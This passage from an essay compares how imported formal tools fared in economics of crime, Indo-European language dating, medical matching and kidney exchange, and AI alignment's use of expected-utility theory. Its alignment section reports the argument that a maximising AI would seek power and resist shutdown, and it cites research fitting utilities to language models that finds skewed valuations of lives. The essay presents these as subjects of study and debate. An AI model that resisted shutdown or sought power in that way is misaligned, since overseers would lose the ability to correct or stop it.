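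Computer science is the main exception. Its growing interest in economics is mostly in game theory and mechanism design, the study of how to write rules, such as those of an auction, so that self-interested participants produce a desired result. A paper on Google's advertising auctions is among those that mathematical disciplines cite most. An auction has explicit rules and a record of every bid, so its designer can soon find out whether bidders behave as the theory predicts. Adoption should therefore be better evidence that the tools are right there than in a field without such records. The most-cited papers also include work by two computer scientists, Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos, which suggests that Coase was right about specialists' ability to learn a valuable technique.

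### Executions and murders

Ehrlich's research on capital punishment was a success by the standard of influence, and it is a good case for checking the market test because supporters of economics imperialism chose it themselves. Stigler praised it. Lazear called it one of the best known and most controversial applications of Becker's theory of punishment, and wrote that people had used its evidence of strong deterrence to support the death penalty.

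Ehrlich's estimates were unstable from the start. When he compared states, he estimated that each execution might prevent around three times as many murders as his historical study had indicated. An expert panel then reviewed the research, especially Ehrlich's. According to Stigler, the panel "did not dispute the existence of deterrence" but demanded far more detail before it would base policy on any result. He complained that people ask for unusually rigorous proof of unpopular conclusions. The panel's 1978 verdict was harsher than his summary suggests. It found no useful evidence in the available studies and doubted that statistical analysis could ever settle whether the death penalty, as Americans practised it, deterred murder. Lazear does not mention this review in his discussion of Ehrlich, written 21 years later.

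Other researchers continued with newer data. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Discussion of Recent Deterrence Studies* lists Joanna Shepherd, Naci Mocan and Kaj Gittings among those who claimed to find a deterrent effect. Others concluded that executions increased murders or made no difference. The National Research Council reviewed these later studies in 2012 and found, as before, that the research could not show which of them was right.

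The committee divided the studies into two types. In panel studies, researchers followed many states or counties over time and compared murder rates with the use of the death penalty. Their results depended heavily on how they measured the risk of execution. Suppose a state executes 3 people in a year when its courts pass 20 death sentences and 400 people commit murder. One researcher could put the risk at 3 in 20 and another at 3 in 400. If the courts had sentenced those 3 people a decade earlier, when they passed 30 death sentences a year, a third researcher could reasonably choose 3 in 30. The committee found no basis for preferring any of the measures in use.

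In time-series studies, researchers usually examined a single place and tested whether murders changed after executions rose above or fell below their trend. Suppose executions rise steadily from 10 a year to 20 and then 30, and potential murderers notice and are deterred. Because 30 is on the trend, this method would not detect the deterrence. And if murders did respond to departures from the trend, the researchers would still have to explain why potential murderers were keeping track of the trend at all.

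The committee applied the same standard to studies that found deterrence, no deterrence or more murders, and it told policymakers to disregard them all. Stigler's complaint about double standards therefore does not apply to this review.

Part of the failure was due to problems with the data that sociologists could not have overcome either. States that use the death penalty more may also give other murderers longer prison terms. The studies left out those terms, so a fall in murders could be due to either policy. Researchers also cannot observe how many murders a state would have had under different laws, so many assumed that punishments varied across states as if by chance, or that people everywhere responded to them in the same way. The committee thought many of the assumptions in this research lacked credibility.

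Economists' treatment of beliefs was a weakness in the tool. In Becker's theory, criminals respond to the penalty they expect, but the theory does not explain how they come to expect it. Economists usually fill this gap by assuming, as Stigler did, that people are right on average about the consequences of their actions, but the committee doubted that potential murderers could even estimate the risk of execution. Without the assumption, the theory predicts only that people who come to fear execution more will commit fewer murders. Researchers cannot test that prediction with figures on executions alone.

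None of this shows that criminals ignore punishment. The committee did not review the much larger literature on prison sentences and other penalties, and it warned readers not to extend its conclusion to them. Capital punishment is also an unusually hard subject to study, so this case cannot show how often untested analyses spread. But for more than thirty years researchers kept adopting an approach whose results could not show whether it was right, and Lazear's premise requires that adopters can tell whether an approach is right.

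### A theory that fits every result

A theory is more likely to spread in this way if it can accommodate whatever researchers find. In the interview that Mäki quotes, Becker admitted that he seldom met decisive evidence against rationality. He said that he starts by assuming that behaviour is rational and then asks whether there is anything he cannot explain on that basis. Researchers who do this with a flexible theory and limited data can usually explain everything they find.

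Economists can explain the murder rate after an increase in executions as the result of maximising behaviour, whether it falls, stays the same or rises. If it falls, potential murderers responded to the harsher expected punishment. If it stays the same, perhaps they had not heard about the executions, or a life sentence already frightened them as much as death. If it rises, perhaps criminals who already faced execution killed witnesses because they had nothing more to lose. Better data on beliefs and prison terms would rule out some of these explanations, but without such data, no result would force economists to give up the theory. They can also publish a paper on each result, so the literature grows whatever they find.

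Becker acknowledged that other researchers start by asking whether some behaviour looks rational or whether another interpretation fits it better. They have to compare the theory with a rival, whereas someone who asks Becker's question can stop at the first rational explanation that works. Mäki points out that where the evidence is not enough to choose between theories, other influences will determine which one researchers accept. If most newcomers to a field learn to ask Becker's question, the theory will gain users there whether or not it is true.

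Flexibility is not always a fault. The economist Oliver Williamson, whom Mäki also quotes, called economics "so incredibly elastic" because it can take in a concept from another field once economists understand the concept's economic content. Becker did this to explain why some restaurants with a queue outside every night do not raise their prices, though they could apparently charge more and still fill every table. He supposed that people like to eat where others want to eat. A higher price would then drive away some diners directly, and others would leave because the restaurant was no longer in demand.

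Becker's explanation attributes a new taste to diners, which preserves the assumption that owners maximise profits. An economist who could add a taste whenever a prediction failed would never have to give the assumption up. But this one can be tested. If Becker is right, a fashionable restaurant that raises its price enough to lose its queue should then lose some of the diners who were willing to pay the new price.

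## What domain knowledge changes: language origins and medical matching

A restaurant owner could test Becker's explanation by raising prices. Researchers can't listen to the people whose language became English, Russian and Hindi, but they have been able to check a tool imported from another field against written records of some of the languages in between and DNA from ancient graves. Economists who redesigned the American job market for new doctors could check their work much sooner, because thousands of applicants used the market every year.

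### A virus model applied to words

Almost half the world's people speak an Indo-European language. These languages descend from Proto-Indo-European, which nobody wrote down. Many linguists believe its speakers lived on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas and began to disperse about 6,500 to 5,500 years ago. In 1987 the archaeologist Colin Renfrew proposed instead that the languages spread with farming from Anatolia, in present-day Turkey, starting perhaps 9,500 years ago. Linguists object that Proto-Indo-European seems to have had words for wheeled vehicles, which people invented long after farming reached Europe.

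*Mapping the origins and expansion of the Indo-European language family* (Bouckaert, Lemey and colleagues, 2012) tested the two hypotheses with a method for finding the source of virus outbreaks. Viruses mutate as they spread, so researchers can compare genetic sequences from different places to work out where an outbreak probably began. Bouckaert's team replaced the sequences with basic vocabulary from 103 living and dead languages.

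The data are the most ordinary words for about 200 meanings. For each meaning, linguists decide which words come from the same root and record their decisions as ones and zeros. The example below is from a later University of California, Berkeley study, *Ancestry-constrained phylogenetic analysis supports the Indo-European steppe hypothesis* (Chang, Cathcart and colleagues, 2015).

| Language | Word for "feather" | Root X | Root Y | Root Z |
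|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | feather | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Greek | ftero | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spanish | pluma | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Friulian | pene, plume | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Persian | par | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model assumes that languages gain and lose these roots by chance over time, much as a virus gains and loses mutations. Languages that share many roots therefore probably separated recently. A computer goes through a huge number of possible family trees and calculates how likely each is to produce the observed ones and zeros.

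To date a tree, the researchers enter the known ages of ancient languages such as Latin. The program uses these ages to estimate how fast words change, letting the rate vary between branches, and then converts the number of changes into years. To map the tree, the researchers assume that each language's location wanders at random along its branch. The program then estimates where the common ancestor was probably spoken, based on where people speak or once spoke the recorded languages. Bouckaert's team also excluded ancestral locations in the sea.

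They found Bayes factors of about 175 and 159 in favour of Anatolia over two versions of the steppe homeland, and described anything above 100 as decisive. A Bayes factor is the odds in favour of a hypothesis after seeing the data divided by the odds before. If someone first thought Anatolia and the steppe equally likely, a Bayes factor of 175 would move the odds to 175 to 1 for Anatolia. The team estimated that the common ancestral language was spoken between about 7,100 and 10,400 years ago.

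They also checked the method on the Romance languages alone, and it correctly placed the common ancestor around Rome. Anatolia still came out ahead when they changed their assumption about how easily people crossed water, and when they used only the ancient languages or only the modern ones, though with only the modern ones the factor fell to about 12. But all these analyses kept the idealisation that no ancient language in the data could be the direct ancestor of a modern one.

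Biochemistry helps justify the model of mutation for viruses. Bradley and Thébault point out that biochemistry is irrelevant to words, so the model needed what they call re-sanctioning. They cite the linguist Paul Heggarty, who argued in 2014 that sounds and word structure are a more reliable guide to family trees than shared vocabulary. Languages borrow words, as English did from French, and a borrowed word can look like evidence of common descent.

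### Latin as a parent or a cousin

Linguists know that the Romance languages come from Latin, and that Irish and Scots Gaelic come from Old Irish. The model had not included this ancestry, so Chang and his colleagues required eight ancient and medieval languages to be the ancestors of 39 modern ones.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose French has replaced 20 words on a list in the 2,000 years since Latin, or one a century. If 60 replacements separate French from Proto-Indo-European, then Proto-Indo-European was spoken 6,000 years ago. But suppose the program treats Latin as a cousin of French and puts their common ancestor 500 years before Latin. The path from Latin to French then goes back 500 years to that ancestor and forward 2,500 years to French, so the same 20 replacements took 3,000 years. At one replacement every 150 years, 60 replacements put Proto-Indo-European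 9,000 years ago.

The real effect was smaller. In Chang and colleagues' own comparisons, removing the constraints made the family 1,100 to 1,200 years older.

The program makes these detours partly because it underestimates how often related languages change in the same way independently. Irish *bolg* and English *belly* come from the same root and both mean "belly". But the Old English word for a belly was *wamb*, and *belg* meant a bag or bellows. A program given only the ones and zeros may infer that English inherited the meaning "belly" through some unrecorded relative of Old English. Medieval texts show that the word for bellows came to mean "stomach" by 1225 and "belly" by 1395. Chang's team found 25 comparable cases in the modern languages descended from Sanskrit, and could explain every one by a common type of change in meaning or word formation.

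With the constraints, their main analysis dated the common ancestor to about 6,000 years ago. Dropping any one of the eight constraints changed the estimate by less than 200 years.

Chang's team also reran the earlier study with its original data, which Bouckaert and his co-author Quentin Atkinson had shared. They reproduced the Anatolian date, then found that removing six poorly recorded languages was alone enough to lower the date and favour the steppe. One of the six was Luvian, a relative of Hittite in ancient Anatolia. At least 33 of its 99 words were wrongly coded as having no relatives. Luvian *pāhur*, for example, is plainly the same word as Hittite *pahhur*, "fire". These mistakes made Luvian seem to have changed more than it had, which made the whole family look older. When the team added the ancestry constraints to the reduced data, the result again favoured the steppe.

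So the error came partly from the model and partly from the word lists. Someone who knew Hittite could have corrected the Luvian list without any statistics. Bouckaert's team had linguistic expertise, since it included Michael Dunn, who created the database they took the words from. Evidently, having a specialist on the team does not guarantee that someone will check every entry.

### When the specialists disagree

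The ancestry constraints also led the program to give too recent a date for the break-up of the Romance languages, only about 1,000 to 1,200 years ago, whereas inscriptions and other texts show regional differences by about 250 CE. Chang's team thought this happened because languages that have just separated often go on changing in parallel, so the program wrongly treats two similar changes as one earlier change. They estimated the size of this error from eight splits with known dates, and after they corrected for it, the dates still favoured the steppe.

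Heggarty instead concluded from the Romance dates that the constraints were wrong. In *Language trees with sampled ancestors* (2023), he and his colleagues let the program infer whether each ancient language was an ancestor or a cousin. Heggarty had criticised the earlier work, but the team he now led included Bouckaert and three of Bouckaert's 2012 co-authors. More than 80 specialists coded a new database of 161 languages. The program classified almost all the ancient languages as cousins and dated the common ancestor to about 8,120 years ago, with a 95 per cent range of 6,740 to 9,610.

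The two teams even disagree about the Latin for "mouth". The classical word was *os*, but Italian *bocca* and French *bouche* come from *bucca*. Heggarty and colleagues say that Romans were using *bucca* for "mouth" in colloquial speech by the time of Cato the Elder, who died in 149 BCE. They take this as a sign that the Romance languages descend from a spoken Latin that already differed from the written language. Chang's team reply that *bucca* usually meant the jaw or lower cheek, and that even authors who wrote colloquially used *os* as the ordinary word for "mouth".

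Both teams know the Latin texts, but they disagree about how to record a word that some people sometimes used in a table of ones and zeros. Heggarty is probably right that written Latin was not exactly the language from which French developed. But a small difference between the two would justify only a short side branch, and the estimated date of the whole family depends on the length of these branches.

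Some linguists were still unconvinced after the data improved. Language Log's *Computational phylogeny of Indo-European* reproduces parts of a 2025 critique by Alexei Kassian and George Starostin, who praise the new database but find the resulting tree even less plausible than the 2012 one. They suspect that unrecognised borrowings and parallel changes still distort the program's results. They also think that 170 meanings may be too few to sort 161 languages reliably, and recommend using fewer languages and representing whole groups by their reconstructed ancestors. They worry that results like these could discredit mathematical methods among historical linguists.

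### What ancient DNA has added

Geneticists have since provided evidence that does not depend on counting words. In *The Genetic Origin of the Indo-Europeans*, Lazaridis, Patterson and colleagues (2025) analysed ancient DNA from 428 people. Many were Yamnaya, herders who appeared on the steppe around 3300 BCE and spread from Hungary to Kazakhstan within about three centuries. The Yamnaya got about four-fifths of their ancestry from an earlier population between the Caucasus and the lower Volga. Bronze Age people in central Anatolia, where Hittite was spoken, got at least a tenth of theirs from the same population.

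This matters because most specialists think the branch containing Hittite was the first to separate. If a single population contributed ancestors to both the Yamnaya and the people of central Anatolia, it could have spoken the language from which both branches came. Lazaridis and his colleagues propose that its speakers were last united between 4400 and 4000 BCE, about 6,400 to 6,000 years ago. This period is close to Chang's date and outside Heggarty's range.

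In Smithsonian magazine's *Ancient DNA Sheds Light on the Origins of Indo-European Languages*, the linguist Guus Kroonen points out that DNA cannot show what language people spoke, because languages are passed on socially, not biologically. The genetic argument also depends partly on linguistics. Based on the DNA alone, the steppe ancestry in Anatolia could have come from several groups, including the Yamnaya. Lazaridis and colleagues consider the Yamnaya an unlikely source partly because linguists think the Anatolian languages split off before the Yamnaya expanded.

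Researchers, including Heggarty's team, now largely agree that migrants from the steppe brought several branches of the family to Europe. Heggarty's team propose an original homeland south of the Caucasus and treat the steppe as a second homeland from which some branches later spread. The remaining dispute is whether the earlier stage took place north or south of the Caucasus. The archaeologist David Anthony, a co-author of the genetic study, told Archaeology magazine (*The First Indo-European Speakers*, 2026) that the northern population "almost certainly" spoke the earliest form of the language. Nobody has settled how the ancestors of the Hittites reached Anatolia. The DNA suggests that they came from the east, but ancient texts record the Anatolian languages mostly in the centre and west.

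The simple Anatolian theory has therefore fared badly since Bouckaert's team found decisive support for it, and four members of the team have endorsed a different theory. The team's Bayes factor of 175 measured how strongly the data favoured Anatolia, assuming that the model and the word lists were sound, but it could not test that assumption.

### Three doctors and three hospitals

In the first half of the twentieth century, American hospitals competed for new doctors by hiring them earlier and earlier. By the 1940s some were making offers almost two years before students graduated. Medical organisations responded by setting up a central match, which first ran in 1952. Students and hospitals ranked one another, and a fixed procedure assigned the posts. Students had noticed that the first proposed procedure could penalise them for ranking a hospital that might turn them down, and the organisers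 replaced it before the match began.

Ten years later the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure called deferred acceptance. They illustrated it with college admissions and marriage, apparently unaware that hospitals were already using a very similar procedure. Deferred acceptance works like this for three doctors and three hospitals with one post each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
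|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hill | City | Lake |
| Ben | Lake | City | Hill |
| Cleo | Lake | Hill | City |
| City Hospital | Ben | Ana | Cleo |
| Lake Hospital | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
| Hill Hospital | Cleo | Ana | Ben |

The doctors each apply to their first choice. Hill receives only Ana's application and holds it without promising her the job. Lake receives applications from Ben and Cleo, holds Ben's and rejects Cleo's. Cleo then applies to Hill, which prefers her to Ana and rejects Ana. Ana applies to City, which has a vacancy. Every doctor now has a place, so the hospitals make their acceptances final, with Ana at City, Ben at Lake and Cleo at Hill.

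Gale and Shapley called such an outcome stable, meaning that no doctor and hospital both prefer each other to their own matches. Ana would prefer Hill, but Hill prefers Cleo. Cleo would prefer Lake, but Lake prefers Ben. The procedure always produces a stable outcome, because a doctor who wants a better post has already applied for it, and the hospital turned her down for someone it liked more. Hospitals only replace an applicant with one they prefer. The procedure must also end, since no doctor applies to the same hospital twice.

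The outcome depends on who applies to whom. If the hospitals make the offers, City asks Ben, Lake asks Ana and Hill asks Cleo, and nobody has a better offer to wait for. This outcome is also stable, and every hospital gets its first choice. But Ben now gets his second choice instead of his first, and Ana gets her third instead of her second.

The economist Alvin Roth showed in 1984 that the American match was equivalent to the version in which hospitals make the offers. He also found evidence from Britain that stability matters in practice. Regions of the National Health Service had tried different ways of assigning new doctors, and both of the stable procedures he studied survived. The regions abandoned four of the six unstable ones after doctors and hospitals began making private arrangements in advance. The two that lasted served small markets, where people who knew one another may have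 felt more pressure to respect the results.

### Couples and the redesign of the match

Gale and Shapley's theorem assumes that each doctor cares only about their own job. By the 1970s more doctors were marrying other doctors, and many couples were finding jobs outside the match because it could not reliably place them near each other. The organisers eventually let couples rank pairs of jobs, but this removes the guarantee that a stable outcome exists.

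Suppose Dee and Eli are a couple who will accept posts only if Dee's is at City and Eli's is at Lake. Finn is single and prefers City to Lake. City prefers Dee to Finn, while Lake prefers Finn to Eli. If the couple take both posts, Finn has no job, so Lake can replace Eli with him. The couple then leave, and Finn moves to the vacancy at City. Lake is now empty and City prefers Dee to Finn, so the couple can take both posts again. No assignment of these three doctors is stable.

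In 1995, when students were complaining that the match favoured hospitals, its board hired Roth to design a new procedure. He worked with Elliott Peranson, whose company had run the match's computing for years. Besides couples, their procedure had to handle doctors who needed one post for their first year of training and another for the years after it, and hospitals that wanted to transfer unfilled posts from one programme to another.

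Their program starts with applications by doctors, as in the example above, but adds a step. When one member of a couple gives up a hospital post because their partner has moved, the program checks whether any doctor the hospital had rejected still wants the post. This can start a cycle like the one involving Finn, so there was no theoretical guarantee that the program would finish.

Roth and Peranson therefore tried it on the rankings that doctors and hospitals had submitted in earlier years. They found stable outcomes despite the couples. The students had been right about the direction of the bias, but having doctors apply instead of hospitals make offers would have changed the result for fewer than one applicant in a thousand.

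The data showed that this was because real doctors rank only the few hospitals that have interviewed them, while in the example everyone ranks everyone. Simulations with such short lists showed that the difference between the two versions shrinks as the market grows. In 2013 Fuhito Kojima, Parag Pathak and Roth proved a related result, that a market with couples is very likely to have a stable outcome if couples are few and lists are short compared with the size of the market.

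The new procedure has run the match since 1998. In 2025 the match offered more than 43,000 posts. Doctors and hospitals keep using it, which is better evidence of its success than a citation count would be, because the procedure was designed to keep people from making their own arrangements. Their continued use does not show that the match is good for doctors in every way. The model takes salaries as given, and in 2002 a group of doctors sued, alleging that the match helped hospitals keep pay down. Congress protected the match from such lawsuits in 2004.

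Roth drew the general lesson in *The Economist as Engineer* (2002), where he compared market design to building suspension bridges. Simple physics explains why a bridge can stand, but the engineer also has to know about metal fatigue, soil and wind, and use tests and computation where the theory gives no answer. Roth thought the simple theory was still needed. Without the idea of stability, he and Peranson would not have known what to look for in the old rankings.

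### What surgeons changed in kidney exchange

Someone who offers a kidney to a relative is often incompatible because of blood type or the patient's antibodies. Two such pairs may be able to exchange donors. If one patient has type A blood and a type B donor, and another has type B blood and a type A donor, each donor can give to the other patient. Doctors suggested such exchanges in the 1980s, and a few hospitals carried them out before economists became involved.

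In 2004 Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver adapted a theory about trading houses to this problem. Each patient points to the best available kidney, and the procedure carries out the exchanges wherever the pointing forms a loop. A loop can include any number of pairs. Surgeons perform all the operations in a loop at the same time, because American law forbids contracts to supply an organ and a donor could otherwise back out after his wife had received a kidney. This made long loops difficult, since two pairs need four operating teams and ten pairs would need twenty.

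The economists set up a kidney exchange programme with surgeons in New England, who wanted to begin with exchanges between two patient-donor pairs at a time. The surgeons also considered most kidneys from compatible living donors about equally good, whereas the theory had assumed that patients ranked them in strict order. The economists rebuilt the model around both points.

They then calculated how many transplants the limit prevented. In simulated pools of 100 incompatible pairs, exchanges between two pairs produced about 50 transplants. Allowing three pairs raised this to about 60, and allowing loops of any length added less than one more transplant. The surgeons were right that very long loops were not worth the trouble, but the economists showed that three-way exchanges were.

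Some exchanges later turned out not to need simultaneous operations. Some people offer a kidney to a stranger and ask for nothing in return. If such a donor starts a chain, every patient can receive a kidney before their partner has to give one. If a donor then backs out, the next pair misses the transplant it was expecting but still has its own kidney to exchange. The surgeon Michael Rees and his colleagues began a chain like this in 2007 and reported ten transplants over eight months. Long chains were especially useful for patients with many antibodies, who were more common in the exchange pools than the early simulations had assumed.

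One reason was that the early models treated patients and their donors as the participants, but hospitals decide which pairs to enter. A hospital can arrange the easy exchanges itself and send only its difficult pairs to a national programme. In 2019 Nikhil Agarwal, Itai Ashlagi and colleagues estimated that fixing this and related failures could increase exchange transplants by 30 to 63 per cent. The economists found this mistake in their own field's design years after it came into use, by studying what hospitals did.

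American hospitals performed a handful of kidney exchange transplants in 2000. By the early 2020s they were performing roughly a thousand a year, out of about 6,000 kidney transplants from living donors. This is a substantial achievement, although about 90,000 Americans were still waiting for a kidney, and some of the recipients would eventually have found another one. The total also does not separate the economists' contribution from those of surgeons, donors and changes in the law.

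### When the missing facts arrived

Economists working on the doctors' match and kidney exchange had a reason to find the missing facts before they finished a design. A surgeon who lacks twenty operating teams will refuse to carry out a twenty-person exchange, however elegant the theory. Linguists had no similar power to block Bouckaert's map, and their most damaging corrections came three years after he published it, from a separate team that had to obtain his data and rerun his program.

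The designers of the match also got clearer answers than researchers on Proto-Indo-European do. They could run a new procedure on old rankings and see which doctors would get a different job. If they had overlooked something important, doctors would start making private arrangements, as they had in Britain. The language researchers can test a method on Latin, whose history they know, but a method that works over 2,000 years may still fail over 8,000.

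Specialists did not simply supply correct facts for the outsiders' models. Historical linguists still disagree about Latin. Surgeons had good reasons for operating simultaneously, but it took people thinking about the structure of exchanges to see when those reasons did not apply. Hirsch and colleagues hoped social scientists would combine "clean models" with "dirty hands", and the kidney exchanges show that each can correct the other.

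Two cases cannot show how often imported tools succeed, or how much it helps to consult specialists early. Both are famous and left unusually good records of what went wrong. To estimate a success rate, someone would have to list all the formal tools that outsiders brought into a field over some period, including the forgotten ones, and find out how each one did. The contrast between the two cases also has more than one explanation. The economists consulted doctors earlier, but they also had an easier task, because they could change the rules of a market until it worked, while nobody can change where the first Indo-European speakers lived.

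## Expected-utility theory applied to AI systems

AI alignment theorists took one of their main models, the agent that maximises expected utility, from economics and decision theory. Lazear observed that economists almost never give up the assumption that people maximise something, and Aumann valued that assumption because it connects different subjects. Neither point is a reason to expect a computer program to maximise anything, so alignment theorists needed their own argument.

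### From axioms to a money pump

Expected-utility theory extends maximisation to choices with uncertain results. Each possible outcome has a number, its utility, and the agent values a gamble at the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Suppose a delivery robot assigns 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 4 to a late one and 0 to a lost one. If a road offers a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 10 per cent chance of loss, its expected utility is 9. If a footpath offers equal chances of arriving on time and arriving late, its expected utility is 7, so the robot takes the road.

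In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility theory if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that, given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z. Independence means that if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to one between Y and Z at the same odds. Continuity means that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

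The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that an agent satisfies the axioms. The usual argument that an agent should satisfy them is the money pump, which Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) explains with a cycle of preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays $1 for each swap it prefers. It starts with A and $10. It pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It now has A and $7, and it will accept the same three offers whenever someone makes them. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* quotes a similar example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone with circular preferences among three Californian cities would waste a lot of money on taxis.

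### Why capable systems might become maximisers

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how anyone can know that a sufficiently advanced AI would reason in probabilities when nobody has seen one. He answers that departing from expected-utility theory leads to dominated strategies, meaning that another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, an agent with cyclic preferences might pay $3 in total to trade A for other options and then back to A, when it could have kept both A and the $3. Yudkowsky expects that any process strong enough to make a system very capable will also remove waste that humans can easily spot. He concludes that people should expect such a system to look like a maximiser of expected utility.

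In reinforcement learning, a program scores a system's attempts at a task and strengthens whatever led to high scores. If the scores depend on results, a system that wastes effort going in circles will do worse than one that doesn't, so training should weaken the habit. Friedman argued similarly that competition closes firms that fall too far short of maximum profit. The argument suits AI systems better than voters or married couples, because developers do select for high scores.

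People who make this argument often add that a maximiser would seek power and resources and resist being shut down, because doing so helps with most goals. The argument therefore moves first from avoiding waste to maximising expected utility, and then from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals in the world.

### Utility without a goal

Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that maximising utility does not imply having goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, whatever a system does, some utility function rates the resulting history above every other. For example, a robot that tosses coins to choose its turns might go left, left, right. If we assign a utility of 1 to that sequence and 0 to all others, the robot has maximised its utility without aiming at anything.

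By the same reasoning, the agent in the money pump can count as rational if its utility depends on how many swaps it has made, and not only on what it holds at the end. The three swaps may then be worth the $3 it paid. Stigler avoided a similar tautology in economics by making a substantial assumption about people, and alignment theorists need to make one about AI systems.

The obvious candidate is that the system has preferences over outcomes and not over the steps that lead to them. When developers reward results, we have some reason to believe this. Grace (2021) disputes Shah's conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that coherence still creates pressure towards goals even if it doesn't strictly imply them. Shah thinks developers will probably build goal-directed systems, but denies that the mathematics shows this. He seems right about the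 mathematics, so a forecast about AI systems has to rest on facts about how people train them.

### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the earlier step, from avoiding waste to maximising, by disputing the axiom of completeness. Suppose someone does not prefer a Fabergé egg to a long-lost wedding album, or the album to the egg. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it, as it would with one of two pots of ten dollars. But they may well still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

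This agent can be money-pumped too. It starts with the egg and a dollar and swaps them for the album, since it prefers neither to the other. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, again preferring neither, and has lost a dollar. But its preferences do not force it to make the second swap. It can adopt a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and a dollar, it would then keep the album rather than take the egg alone.

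Thornley shows that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer. Such an agent avoids the money pump without maximising expected utility. Gustafsson gives money pumps for completeness and the other three axioms, but those for the other three assume completeness, so they do not apply to this agent either, because its preferences are incomplete. Gustafsson is also arguing about what rationality requires, whereas alignment theorists want to predict what trained systems will do.

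One reader replied to *There are no coherence theorems* that Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness and must rule out other ways of exploiting an agent with incomplete preferences. Others complain that he defines a coherence theorem too strictly, since Yudkowsky claimed only that avoiding a certain kind of waste goes with a certain kind of consistency. This is a reasonable defence of the word "theorem", but it does not support the prediction that capable systems will be maximisers.

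Thornley's argument shows that an agent could avoid waste without being a maximiser, but it does not show that training will produce such an agent. His rule also requires a record of what the agent has turned down, so a system that starts each task with no memory of the last could still lose its dollar. The rule does not help an agent with the circular preferences described above, because the proof assumes transitivity.

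### Human values as preferences

Alignment researchers also use expected-utility theory to model the people AI systems are supposed to serve. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton (2024) argue that preferences are a poor account of human values. A preference records which option someone ranks higher but not the reasons. Some values may be impossible to compare on one scale, which would leave gaps in a person's preferences. Expected-utility theory also has no standard for which preferences are acceptable, so bigoted preferences can meet its requirements if they are consistent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

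Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that he is giving up smoking, and a week later asks it to order cigarettes. His choice suggests that he prefers to smoke, but what he said earlier is better evidence of what he values. An economist could reply that the options need a fuller description, such as "smoking after having resolved to stop". His choice would then be consistent with the theory, but so would any other choice if the options were described in enough detail, which is Shah's objection again.

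A more practical reply is that developers need something they can measure. People can easily say which of two answers is better, and a common training method fits a single score to many such choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof that this method unavoidably loses some welfare when users want different things. For example, suppose 60 per cent of users always choose the shorter answer, though they hardly care which they get, while 40 per cent always choose the longer one because they badly need the detail. A score fitted to their choices will favour short answers. This counts against relying on one score, but negotiated standards have a drawback too, because somebody has to write them and settle disputes about what they mean.

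### Fitting utilities to language models

Researchers can now test the idealisation on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented 23 models with pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and had them reply with only "A" or "B". In this research, a model "prefers" the outcome it picks more often, whether or not it has any feelings about it.

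The list contains nearly 125,000 possible pairs, so the team asked about a selection, usually ten times each and with the options in both orders. They then gave every outcome *x* an average utility *μₓ* and a variance *σₓ²*, which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one answer to the next. The predicted chance that a model picks *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*)/√(*σₓ²* + *σᵧ²*))

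where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should pick the better one 84 per cent of the time. If the averages are equal, it should pick each half the time. The team fitted these numbers to some of the answers and checked whether they predicted the rest.

The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for more capable models, as measured by a standard multiple-choice exam. If a model chose by tossing coins, its preferences would form a cycle like the one in the money pump in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets did. The larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option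 with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they get larger. Some of the values were alarming. For example, the utilities they fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

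The researchers also found that the rankings of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed much the same across seven languages, and when the questions contained typing errors or used different labels for the options. But the order of the options mattered. When models had no clear preference, they often gave the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. The researchers treated this as indifference and averaged over both orders, which turned "always A" into a 50–50 choice. The fitted utilities then predicted the other answers better. But an even split could also be a sign of a preferential gap, and distinguishing the two requires improving one of the options and asking again.

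### Better options and reversed questions

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested how models' choices change when the options improve. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, then compared every version with the same 30 other statements. If a model prefers an outcome to a statement, improving the outcome should not make the model less likely to pick it. If a model picks the seven versions, in that order, over a statement 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90 per cent of the time, it fails the test for that statement because of the drop from 50 to 48.

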